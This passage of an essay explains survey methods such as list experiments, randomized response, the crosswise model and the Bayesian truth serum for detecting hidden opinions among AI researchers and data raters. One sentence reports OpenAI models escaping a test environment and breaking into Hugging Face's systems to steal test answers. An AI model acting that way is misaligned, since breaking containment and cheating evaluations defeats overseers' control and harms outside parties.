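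Respondents may also disagree about who the audience is. Blair and colleagues report that participants in the Afrobarometer, a series of surveys in African countries, varied widely in who they thought was behind it. Similarly, an AI researcher who suspects that campaigners commissioned a survey may answer differently from one who takes it for ordinary academic work. Organisers could ask respondents who they think will see their answers and what those people would like to hear.

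### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies publicly took the same position on a contentious subject by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. The published list has 1,171 signatories, though *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a slightly higher number the day after the statement came out.

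The threshold model offers one explanation. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A public list of names lets employees see that people at rival companies share their concern, and that everyone else knows it too. The most prominent names probably made signing safer. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, which meant that many junior employees could sign without contradicting their bosses.

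But Schulman was describing what the statement might achieve, and didn't say that anyone had been hiding an opinion. The senior signatories could also have led people to falsify in the other direction. An employee who privately thought the statement alarmist might have worried that colleagues would notice a missing signature. The assumption that one voice hardly matters is also doubtful for a chief executive, who may well sign to change the outcome.

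Alternatively, new evidence may have changed people's minds. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years on evaluations of AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, described being repeatedly surprised despite constantly revising predictions. Nolan also points to a recent security breach in which two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

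The breach might also have given people who were already worried something to point to, leading them to speak without changing their minds. So the statement's appearance soon after the breach doesn't show whether the breach changed their minds. Other signatories may have neither changed their minds nor overcome any fear. The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A person could have held such a moderate view for years without anyone offering them a statement to sign.

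Confidential answers from the same employees before and after the statement would help distinguish between these explanations. If evidence changed minds, private support for pacing AI should have risen as the evidence came in, even among people who never saw the list of names. If fear had kept people quiet, private support should have already been high before the statement, and employees should have underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them. Asking people afterwards what they used to think is much less reliable, because once a view becomes respectable, they have a reason to say they always held it.

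The order of the signatures could provide weaker evidence. In a cascade, people would tend to sign soon after colleagues they know, and the most cautious would sign last. But colleagues who know each other also read the same news, so they might sign at similar times even without a cascade. An experiment would separate these explanations better. The organisers of a future statement could show some randomly chosen employees the number of signatures so far, show others a summary of recent safety incidents, and compare how many in each group sign. They would also need to record how many people saw the statement and declined, because a list of signatories leaves those people out.

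### Can a threshold story be wrong?

Once an event is over, a threshold story can explain almost any result. Usually nobody measured people's thresholds beforehand, so they can be called low if a thousand people sign a statement and high if only ten do. Readers may be more suspicious of such explanations because researchers have used related models to study such different things. The sociologists Macy and Evtushenko mention audience booing, crime sprees, failed share offerings and the rise in autism diagnoses.

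Kuran makes a similar complaint about other theories of revolution. After a revolution, people talk openly about old grievances, from which "almost any writer with a modicum of imagination" can construct an explanation. Hardly anyone foresaw the Iranian Revolution. A CIA study in September 1977 concluded that the Shah's position was very secure, but he left the country 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

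Kuran's *Now out of Never* predicts that revolutions will keep surprising the world because people conceal the private preferences a forecaster would need to know. Kuran doesn't claim to forecast them any better than others can. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that it can be impossible to know what circumstances would lead people to reveal their views. In 1995 Kuran argued that a theory that accurately forecast revolutions, including their timing, would refute his prediction.

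That makes the prediction testable, but continued surprises are only weak evidence for preference falsification. Any theory in which revolutions are hard to foresee would also predict them, including one in which nobody hides anything. Kurzman (2011) suggests a possible theory of this kind in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, using evidence from Iran to argue that people in a revolution are mostly confused. They act on guesses about what others will do, and those guesses can change quickly in ways that neither participants nor observers can predict. If so, many people may have no fixed threshold to discover in advance.

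The theory's assumptions are easier to test than its account of a particular event. Researchers can check whether people answer differently in private, and whether they speak more freely after learning how many others agree. Either check could provide evidence against the theory before any cascade occurs. If employees of AI companies gave the same answers in public as in private, there would be no hidden opinion for a cascade to reveal.

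## Detecting misreporting by varying privacy and hiding individual answers

The simplest way to find out whether an audience changes people's answers is to decide at random who has one. A labelling firm could tell half of its raters that a reviewer will see their names and scores, and tell the other half, truthfully, that nobody can link their scores to them. Because chance decides which half a rater joins, the two halves should have much the same private opinions on average. The effect is then a subtraction:

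effect of being seen = average answer with an audience − average answer without one

If the named raters give a joke about religion an average harm score of 55 and the anonymous raters give it 40, being identifiable raised the average by 15 points. The firm can measure this effect without knowing how harmful the joke is or what any particular rater privately thinks.

### What privacy experiments assume

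The anonymous raters have to believe the promise. If many suspect that the firm can still trace their scores, the experiment compares strong pressure with slightly weaker pressure, and the 15 points will understate the bias. Researchers can check by asking participants afterwards who they thought would see their answers. They should also assign people to the two groups only after everyone has agreed to take part, because people willing to answer under their own names may hold different views from those who aren't.

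People may answer falsely even in private. Höglinger and Jann's *More is not always better* describes a 2008 study in which Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau asked university alumni about poor academic performance and checked their answers against the university's grade records. Some alumni spoke to a telephone interviewer, some used an automated telephone system and others filled in a web form. False denials were most common with the interviewer but still common in the other two groups. Without the grade records, the researchers would have seen that the interviewer made a difference, but not how much misreporting remained.

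Privacy can also make answers worse, since anonymous people have less reason to be careful. Höglinger and Jann cite work by Lelkes and colleagues in which complete anonymity made people's reports less truthful. A labelling firm could test for carelessness by including comparisons that nobody has a reason to lie about, such as the two goldfish poems. If anonymity changes the scores for the religious joke but not the choice between the poems, fear of the reviewer explains the change better than carelessness does.

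### Telling people which answer the researcher wants

Researchers can't easily remove people's wish to please them, but they can strengthen it and measure how much the answers change. Economists call the effect of this wish on answers experimenter demand. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured it in 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest in a risky project.

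About 19,000 people took part online, most of them workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the weak version, de Quidt and colleagues told one randomly chosen group that they expected people who saw these instructions to invest more than they normally would, and told another group that they expected people to invest less. The strong version began "You will do us a favor if you" and then asked for more or less than usual.

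The averages under the two opposite hints put bounds on what people would do if they had no wish to please:

average after the "less" hint ≤ average with no wish to please ≤ average after the "more" hint

This requires that people don't generally defy the hints. De Quidt and colleagues tested this by having people do the same task before and after a strong hint. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move, and 5% moved the other way. The hints must also be stronger than any clues the study already contained, which can't be tested directly.

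After the weak hints, the gap between the two averages was 0.13 standard deviations on average across the tasks, and in most tasks it was not clearly different from zero. (The standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person.) After the strong hints, the average gap was 0.6 standard deviations, with a range of 0.23 to 1.06. If harm scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gaps would be about 3 and 15 points. De Quidt and colleagues think most studies give subtler clues than even their weak hints, so demand probably distorts ordinary results only modestly.

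Like raters, Mechanical Turk workers need good approval ratings to keep getting work, which might make them unusually eager to please. But when de Quidt and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with a panel representative of the US population, the panel responded about as strongly as the workers had.

These bounds only cover the wish to please whoever runs the study. An AI researcher may not care what a survey team hopes to find but still worry about an employer seeing the answer. A hint from the survey team wouldn't change that worry, so a narrow gap between the two averages wouldn't rule out a lot of falsification. Raters may fear the same firm that asks the questions, because the labelling firm sets the task and also decides who gets more work. But they might take a hint from the firm as an instruction, which could make the bounds too wide to be useful.

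### Counting items on a list

Researchers can also keep the audience but hide each person's answer from it. In a list experiment, people report how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used one in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* to ask Mississippi voters about a 2011 referendum on declaring that life begins at conception. A control group heard four items: discussing politics with family or friends, voting for Governor Phil Bryant, paying union dues, and giving money to a Tea Party candidate or organisation. Another randomly chosen group heard the same items plus voting yes in the referendum.

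Because the groups are otherwise alike, the extra item should account for any difference between their average counts:

estimated share = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

Averages of 2.3 and 1.9, for instance, would imply that 40% voted yes.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, called "no design effect", is that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people count the others. Someone who has just heard the abortion item might become more guarded about the Tea Party. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) provides a test for this. An extra item can only leave a person's count unchanged or raise it by one, so if fewer people report a count of three or more when the list is longer, the assumption has probably failed.

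The other assumption, "no liars", is that people count the sensitive item truthfully. This is most doubtful when the count would reveal their answer to that item. In a ceiling effect, someone to whom all five items apply says "four" because an honest "five" would reveal that the sensitive item applies. A floor effect can occur when few or none of the ordinary items apply. In Mississippi, the embarrassing answer was having voted no, which a count of zero on the longer list revealed. Including items that seldom go together, such as union dues and Tea Party donations, makes extreme counts rarer.

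Inattentive respondents cause a different error. People who pick a number at random from 0 to 4 average 2, while people who pick from 0 to 5 average 2.5. If 10% of respondents in each group do this, a list experiment will estimate that 5% of people have the trait even when nobody does.

Like other kinds of privacy, list experiments can't correct for self-deception, but their main practical drawback is noise. Blair and colleagues consider a survey of 2,000 people in which half have the sensitive trait. A direct question has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 4.1 for a list experiment. The list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to be as precise as the direct question is with 2,000. It is noisier because only half the sample sees the sensitive item, and because people differ in how many of the ordinary items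 apply to them, which obscures the sensitive item's effect.

A biased direct question can therefore still come closer to the truth than a list experiment. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 respondents, the direct question's bias has to exceed about 5.5 percentage points before a list experiment is more accurate. Researchers can reduce the noise by giving everyone two lists with different ordinary items and adding the sensitive item to only one, chosen at random. This roughly halves the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with a single list.

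### Randomized response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed using chance to protect each answer. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, explain the method, called randomized response, with a die. In a survey of an AI company's employees, each employee might roll a die in private. If it shows 1 or 2, they respond to the statement "I think my company is moving too fast". Otherwise, they respond to the opposite statement, "I don't think my company is moving too fast". They report only "true" or "false", and nobody else knows which statement they were responding to.

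Let p be the probability of getting the sensitive statement, here 1/3. The share of employees who hold the sensitive view can then be estimated as:

estimated share = (observed share of "true" answers + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 55% answer "true", the estimate is (0.55 + 0.333 − 1) / (0.667 − 1), or 35%. If 35% of employees do think the company is moving too fast, a third of them get that statement and answer "true", which makes 11.7% of all employees. Two-thirds of the other 65% get the opposite statement and also answer "true", which adds 43.3%. The total is 55%, matching the share who answered "true".

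The privacy comes at the cost of precision. For n respondents, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = share of "true" × (1 − share of "true") / (n × (2p − 1)²)

With 1,000 employees, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, it would be about 1.5 points. The company would need roughly ten times as many employees to get the same precision from the die.

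Moving p closer to 0 or 1 reduces the noise but weakens the protection. If employees respond to the sensitive statement on any roll except a 6, p is 5/6 and the standard error falls to about 2.3 points. But an employee who answers "true" now has a 73% chance of holding the sensitive view, and a manager could draw conclusions from that. At p = 1/2 the answers contain no information about anyone's view, and the formula divides by zero.

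A common variant, forced response, has the chance device tell some people to say "yes" or "no" whatever the truth is. Some respondents who are told to say "yes" refuse because it might make them look guilty. When Höglinger and Jann used this variant to ask whether people had cheated in a game, one of their estimates of the cheating rate was slightly below zero, which can easily happen if people ignore an instruction to say "yes".

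### The crosswise model and its false positives

The crosswise model was meant to avoid these problems. Respondents see a sensitive question alongside a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February, and report only whether their two answers are the same or different. Neither response looks safer, and respondents don't need a die. Warner's formula still applies, but p is now the probability of a "yes" to the birthday question, and the share of "same" answers replaces the share of "true" ones.

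Researchers usually judged the crosswise model by whether it produced higher estimates of embarrassing behaviour than direct questions did. They reasoned that people hide such behaviour but don't invent it, so a higher estimate must be more accurate. The model did well by that standard. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas compared results for 141 items and found that the model's estimates were 4.9 percentage points higher on average.

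Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested this reasoning by asking about things almost nobody has experienced. Their survey on organ donation and health asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. The method had produced false positives, meaning it counted people as having a trait they don't have.

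Random answering could produce figures like these. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so if 16% of respondents chose between "same" and "different" by chance, the estimate for a trait nobody has would be 8%. Höglinger and Diekmann found signs that some people had rushed through the instructions and that some of the harmless questions worked poorly, but no single cause explained all the errors.

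Höglinger and Jann studied the problem with 6,505 Mechanical Turk workers, who could win a $2 bonus in one of two dice games and were later asked whether they had cheated. In the first game, players privately predicted the roll of an on-screen die, then reported whether they had been right. One in six should have been right by luck, and the number of extra wins implied that about 25% had cheated. Fewer than 5% of those asked directly admitted cheating, while the estimate from the crosswise model was a little over 15%.

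The crosswise estimate was closer to the truth, but partly because it counted some honest players as cheaters. The model identified nearly 30% of the cheaters, compared with 10% for the direct question, and misclassified about 11% of the honest players. Because honest players outnumbered cheaters three to one, those misclassified made up about half of the crosswise estimate.

In the other game, players had to roll a six, and the software recorded the roll. Only about 5% cheated, and asking directly gave an estimate close to this rate. The crosswise estimate was about 8 points too high. Across the two games, none of the three indirect methods that Höglinger and Jann tried was more accurate overall than asking directly.

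False-positive rates in these studies ranged from 5% to 12%, so the average gain of 4.9 points that Schnell and Thomas report could consist largely of errors. This risk is greatest for rare opinions. If only 3% of an AI company's staff wanted to halt all AI development, a crosswise survey could easily produce an estimate of 10% and appear to have uncovered a hidden minority.

#### Evidence in favour of hiding answers

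Results from Mississippi are more encouraging. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared their estimates with the official referendum results in 19 counties. In most counties, the direct question understated the "no" vote by more than 20 percentage points. The list experiment came closer, and randomized response and an endorsement experiment came closer still. An endorsement experiment asks people to evaluate something harmless and randomly varies whether the question links it to the sensitive subject.

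Höglinger and Diekmann object that researchers can't use official totals to tell whether individual answers are honest, since false denials and false admissions may cancel out. In their own survey, the crosswise model had a false-positive rate of 7% for a question about a school qualification, yet its overall estimate was almost correct. The errors would not necessarily cancel out for a question with a different true rate.

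Differences in procedure may also explain the conflict. Rosenfeld and colleagues surveyed people by telephone and think the practice round was important. The dice games and the health survey took place online, as AI risk surveys usually do, so their discouraging results are probably the better guide. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch consider misunderstanding a possible cause of false positives, which comprehension checks or more educated respondents might reduce. AI researchers might follow the instructions better than most people, though they could still rush through a survey.

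Surveys that use these methods on AI researchers should include a question whose true answer is "no" for everyone, such as whether the respondent has ever been to the Moon. If the method estimates that 6% of respondents have, its other estimates are suspect too.

### How many respondents each method needs

An AI risk survey about as large as the one by Grace and colleagues, with 2,800 respondents, could ask a direct question about a sensitive opinion and also run a list experiment, with 1,400 people in each list group. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard errors are:

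list experiment: √(1/1,400 + 1/1,400) = 0.038

direct question, with about half answering yes: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,800) = 0.009

difference between them: √(0.038² + 0.009²) = 0.039

A survey has an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level if the true gap is about 2.8 times its standard error. Here that is 2.8 × 0.039, or about 11 percentage points. Blair and colleagues found that the gap is typically under 10 points in other fields, so even a survey this large could miss a bias of typical size.

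At a laboratory with 250 staff, the gap would have to be much larger, about 37 points by the same calculation, for the list experiment to be likely to detect it. If 20% of the staff said when asked directly that the company was moving too fast, the true figure would have to be around 57%.

The following table gives the smallest gap, in percentage points, that each method could detect with 80% probability. The figures hold if about half of people answer yes and everyone follows the instructions. In the privacy experiment, half the respondents answer under their names and half anonymously. With the other methods, everyone answers both a direct question and an indirect one.

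| Method | 2,800 respondents | 250 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy experiment | 5 | 18 |
| Single list | 11 | 37 |
| Double list | 8 | 27 |
| Randomized response with a die (p = 1/3) | 8 | 28 |
| Crosswise model with January or February birthdays | 5 | 16 |

The crosswise model can produce false positives as large as the 5-point gap it could detect, despite its apparent precision. The privacy experiment avoids this problem because it asks everyone an ordinary question.

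The order of the questions matters too. In an early trial, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that people were more likely to refuse the indirect questions after they had heard the direct one, so the researchers always asked the direct question last.

### Choosing a method for raters and for AI researchers

Privacy experiments suit raters best. Labelling firms employ many raters, and each rater judges many responses, so a firm could vary the privacy of the same person's work from one batch to the next. A developer also needs to know which response each label favours, which list experiments can't show. Developers can, however, train a reward model on labels with random noise added. List experiments could still help measure how common falsification is. For example, a firm with several thousand raters could include the item "I have given a score I disagreed with because of what a reviewer might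 think" in a list.

For a large survey of AI researchers, a privacy experiment is again the most efficient choice. Many respondents would drop out if the organisers told half of them that their names would be published, so it would be better to promise everyone ordinary confidentiality and give a random half stronger protection. For example, an outside organisation could collect that half's answers without recording who sent them. This design would reveal only the misreporting that the extra protection removes. The organisers could add a double list if they expect a large bias.

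None of these methods can reliably detect a moderate bias among 250 staff at one laboratory. Combining responses from about ten laboratories would help, but the overall result could hide large differences between them. Payment rules that reward truthful answers are another possibility.

Survey teams would also have to adapt the indirect methods to questions about probability. List experiments and randomized response use statements that are true or false of a person, while respondents to AI risk surveys give a number. A team could use a statement such as "I think the chance of human extinction from AI is at least 10%", but this would show only how many people agree, not their exact estimates. Covering 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% would take four statements, and giving each to a separate quarter of the sample would double the standard errors compared with giving one statement to everyone.

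Alternatively, respondents could add the day of the month on which their mother was born to their percentage and report only the total. The days average about 16, so the organisers could subtract 16 from the average total to estimate the average probability. The protection is weaker at the extremes, since a total of 3 can only come from someone who puts the risk at 2% or less, and a total of 90 from someone who puts it at 59% or more. This method also gives only the mean, which a few very high answers can raise considerably, whereas AI risk surveys usually report the median.

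## Rewarding truthful answers when no answer can be checked

When a question will eventually have an answer, organisers can pay people in a way that makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks there is a 20% chance of rain tomorrow, and the organisers pay by the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and what happens:

payment = $100 × (1 − (outcome − forecast)²)

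The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 20% and reports 20% earns $36 if it rains and $96 if it doesn't, which averages $84 by their own odds. Reporting 5% would average $81.75, and reporting 50% would earn $75 whether or not it rains. In general, a forecaster who believes p but reports r earns an average of $100 × (r − p)² less than they would by reporting p, so an honest report has the highest average payment.

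Economists call a rule with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Another is the log score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then occurs gets an infinitely bad score.

Scoring rules such as the Brier score are for settings where the organiser eventually learns the truth, as *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) points out. They don't work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect if it happened. Forecasters would be paid only if humanity survived, in which case a forecast of 0% earns the most, so the Brier score would reward them for writing 0% whatever they believed. Answers about matters of taste also can't be scored this way, because there is no outcome to compare them with.

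### Scoring one person's answer against another's

Without an outcome to check against, organisers can still compare people's answers with each other. Paying people to agree would encourage them to guess the popular answer. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) instead proposed a rule called peer prediction, which uses each person's answer to forecast someone else's and pays the first person according to how accurate that forecast is.

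Suppose a labelling firm knows from experience that the next rater prefers response A 70% of the time when the current rater prefers A, and 40% of the time when the current rater prefers B. The firm uses each rater's report to forecast the chance that the next rater will choose A, entering 70% if they report A and 40% if they report B. It then scores the forecast against the next rater's label. A rater who prefers B thinks the chance is 40%, so reporting B gets the firm to enter the forecast they believe. Reporting A would add (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.09, to their average Brier penalty. For the same reason, a rater who prefers A does better on average by reporting A.

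Peer prediction requires the firm to know the 70% and 40% figures in advance and the rater to expect the next rater to be honest. If all the other raters always report A, a rater who reports A receives a penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.36 for reporting B. Everyone would also earn more by always reporting A than by being honest, when the average penalty is between 0.21 and 0.24. So if the raters at a firm already give the answer they think a reviewer wants, a newcomer earns more under peer prediction by doing the same.

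### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec published a method that doesn't require organisers to know such figures. In the Bayesian truth serum, respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of respondents will choose each option. Each answer then earns an information score:

information score = log(actual share choosing the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

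(The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) The score is positive if an answer proves more common than people collectively predicted. Respondents also earn a score for their predictions:

prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × log(predicted share / actual share)

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If the two scores have equal weight, all respondents' totals add up to zero, so one person's gain is matched by other people's losses. Weaver and Prelec's *Creating Truth Telling* therefore describes the survey as a zero-sum contest.

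Honest answers tend to be surprisingly common because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who is worried about AI will usually give a higher estimate of how many people are worried than someone who isn't. A worried person therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people are worried.

#### A worked example

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of AI laboratory. In a worried laboratory, 60% of employees privately think development is moving too fast, and in a calm one, 20% do. Employees know all of this but don't know which kind they work in.

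An employee who thinks development is too fast is more likely to be in a worried laboratory. By Bayes' rule the probability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, so they predict that 50% of their colleagues will say "too fast". An employee who disagrees puts the chance of being in a worried laboratory at one in three, and predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the information scores (using natural logarithms) are:

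| Answer | Score in a worried laboratory | Score in a calm laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| "Too fast" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| "Not too fast" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

For the worried employee, answering "too fast" has an expected score of 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about +0.11, while answering "not too fast" has an expected score of −0.19. For the employee who isn't worried, the expected score is about +0.05 for "not too fast" and about −0.28 for "too fast". Both have a higher expected score if they tell the truth, even though neither knows which kind of laboratory they are in.

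The prediction score gives respondents a reason to take the second task seriously. In a worried laboratory, someone who predicts 50% loses 0.02 points, while someone who predicts 33% loses 0.15.

#### What the theorem assumes

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. But lying can be an equilibrium too. If every employee in the example gave the opposite of their real answer and predicted the shares accordingly, they would all earn the same as if they had been honest.

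The proof also requires a very large group, so that one person's answer doesn't noticeably change the averages. Later versions of the method work with small groups.

The common prior is the assumption most likely to fail among AI researchers. It requires respondents to start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and to differ only because each knows their own opinion. Suppose a worried researcher thinks a few famous people have made concern about AI look more common than it is. This researcher will expect fewer people to answer "too fast" than colleagues predict, and so can expect to score better by answering "not too fast".

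Few respondents would work through the logarithms. Most have to take the organisers' word that the scoring rewards honesty, so the method depends on trust as well as on the theorem.

### Asking psychologists about their own misconduct

The closest precedent for a truth-serum survey of AI researchers is *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012). The researchers emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, ranging from leaving some measurements out of a paper to making up data. The survey was anonymous, and 2,155 people (36%) responded, though a third of them didn't finish.

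Respondents also estimated what percentage of other psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what percentage of those would admit it. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores, so they gave money to charity instead. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by an algorithm published in the journal *Science*, and gave them a link to the article. They told the control group only that there would be a donation.

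| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early after finding the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Failing to report all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Selectively reporting studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
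| Failing to report all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |

The truth serum tended to have a larger effect on practices that respondents considered harder to defend, where one would expect the most false denials. But this relationship was much weaker without the question about falsification, to which few people in either group answered yes. Only two of the ten differences, those for stopping early and for presenting findings as predicted, were statistically significant after John and colleagues corrected for testing ten practices. Across the nine practices other than falsification, the average admission rate was 33.0% without the truth serum and 36.6% with it.

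The scoring rule may not have caused the increase. People in the truth serum group received both a request to be truthful and an incentive, and the study couldn't separate their effects. A plain reminder that honesty matters might have worked just as well.

John and colleagues also assumed that higher admission rates are more accurate, but the crosswise model's false positives have since weakened that assumption. The truth serum doesn't mask individual answers, so it avoids the confusion that probably caused many of those errors. Still, a psychologist who has just read that an algorithm will score their truthfulness might count borderline cases as misconduct.

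The answer options also affected how much people admitted. In a smaller survey, John and colleagues asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Apparently some people who had done something once or twice rounded it down to "no". Changing the options raised admissions by a larger proportion than the truth serum did, and it cost nothing.

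The psychologists Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz criticised the study in 2016 for treating the share of people who had ever used a practice as a measure of how common it is in research. When they also asked German psychologists how often they repeated each practice, their estimates of prevalence were far lower. They worried that inflated figures might make bad practices seem normal. An AI risk survey that exaggerated how many researchers hold a controversial view could have a similar effect, since people are more willing to state a view they think is common.

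#### Estimating what others would admit

The extra questions gave John and colleagues another way to estimate the true rates:

estimated true share = share who admit it / share of those involved who would admit it, as colleagues estimate

An AI risk survey could use the same method. If 30% of researchers say the risk of extinction is at least 10%, and respondents think that 60% of researchers with that view would say so in a survey, the estimated share who hold it is 50% (30% divided by 60%).

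The result is only as accurate as the respondents' guesses, and people guess badly when everyone in their group hides the same opinion. In the truth serum group, 1.7% of psychologists admitted falsifying data, but the researchers' combined estimate was 9%. That estimate averages the admission rate with two figures that depend on what psychologists suspect about each other, so suspicion could account for much of the difference.

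### Predicting other forecasters

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, pays people only for predicting other people's views and doesn't ask for their own. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes it for questions whose answers can never be checked. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups, and each forecaster earns more the closer they come to the other group's median forecast. If they expect the others to work hard and report what they find, their best strategy is to do the same.

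Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could also settle on a poorly researched answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to win the prize.

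To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. They offered one group $100 prizes for the best Brier scores. The reciprocal scoring group could win the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. A control group could win the prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the reciprocal scoring group was about as accurate as the Brier score group, and both were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier score group.

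These results are good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort, but not that it gets them to reveal embarrassing opinions, because forecasting the oil price doesn't put anyone's reputation at risk.

#### Why the answer may not be what the forecaster believes

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters might shade their answers if they expect the others to be biased. Their own model shows by how much. If a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, their best report is:

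report = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

Suppose an AI researcher privately puts the risk of extinction at 20% but expects colleagues to report 5%. If the researcher cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they should report 8.75%. A bigger prize would move the report closer to 5%. The problem disappears in the model because each forecaster has only unbiased information and expects the others' information to be unbiased too, so their own estimate equals their prediction of the average.

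Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster who knows the others have strong track records shouldn't expect them to be biased. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly. But nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and researchers who disagree about AI often think the other side is biased.

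Reciprocal scoring measures what people think others will say. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% and one who puts it at 3% can both correctly predict that the median answer will be 5%, and both will earn the prize. If their colleagues falsify their answers, an accurate prediction will match the falsified answers.

Perceived consensus is still worth measuring. If most researchers privately say 20% and predict that their colleagues will say 5%, the gap is direct evidence of pluralistic ignorance, or at least of colleagues who hide their views. But a survey can only reveal this gap if it includes a separate question about what respondents themselves believe.

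### The 23% that wasn't a probability

The difference caused confusion in a prominent survey of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Many of the questions have answers that anyone will be able to check, such as how much electricity AI uses.

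One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and people could easily disagree later about which description had come true. To make the answers scorable, the organisers asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match when asked in 2030. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". The report originally described this result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

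Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to an online forum, noticed the problem. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set it out in November 2025 with an example. Imagine an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. They think the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if it does happen, and with 20% probability if it doesn't. For them, the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is:

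0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

The actual question asked for a share of panellists, not a probability. If the expert expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, the best prediction under squared error, which LEAP uses, is again 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%. The same beliefs can therefore produce answers of 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

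titotal doubts that many respondents worked this out in the middle of a long survey, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. Nobody can now tell which question each person was answering.

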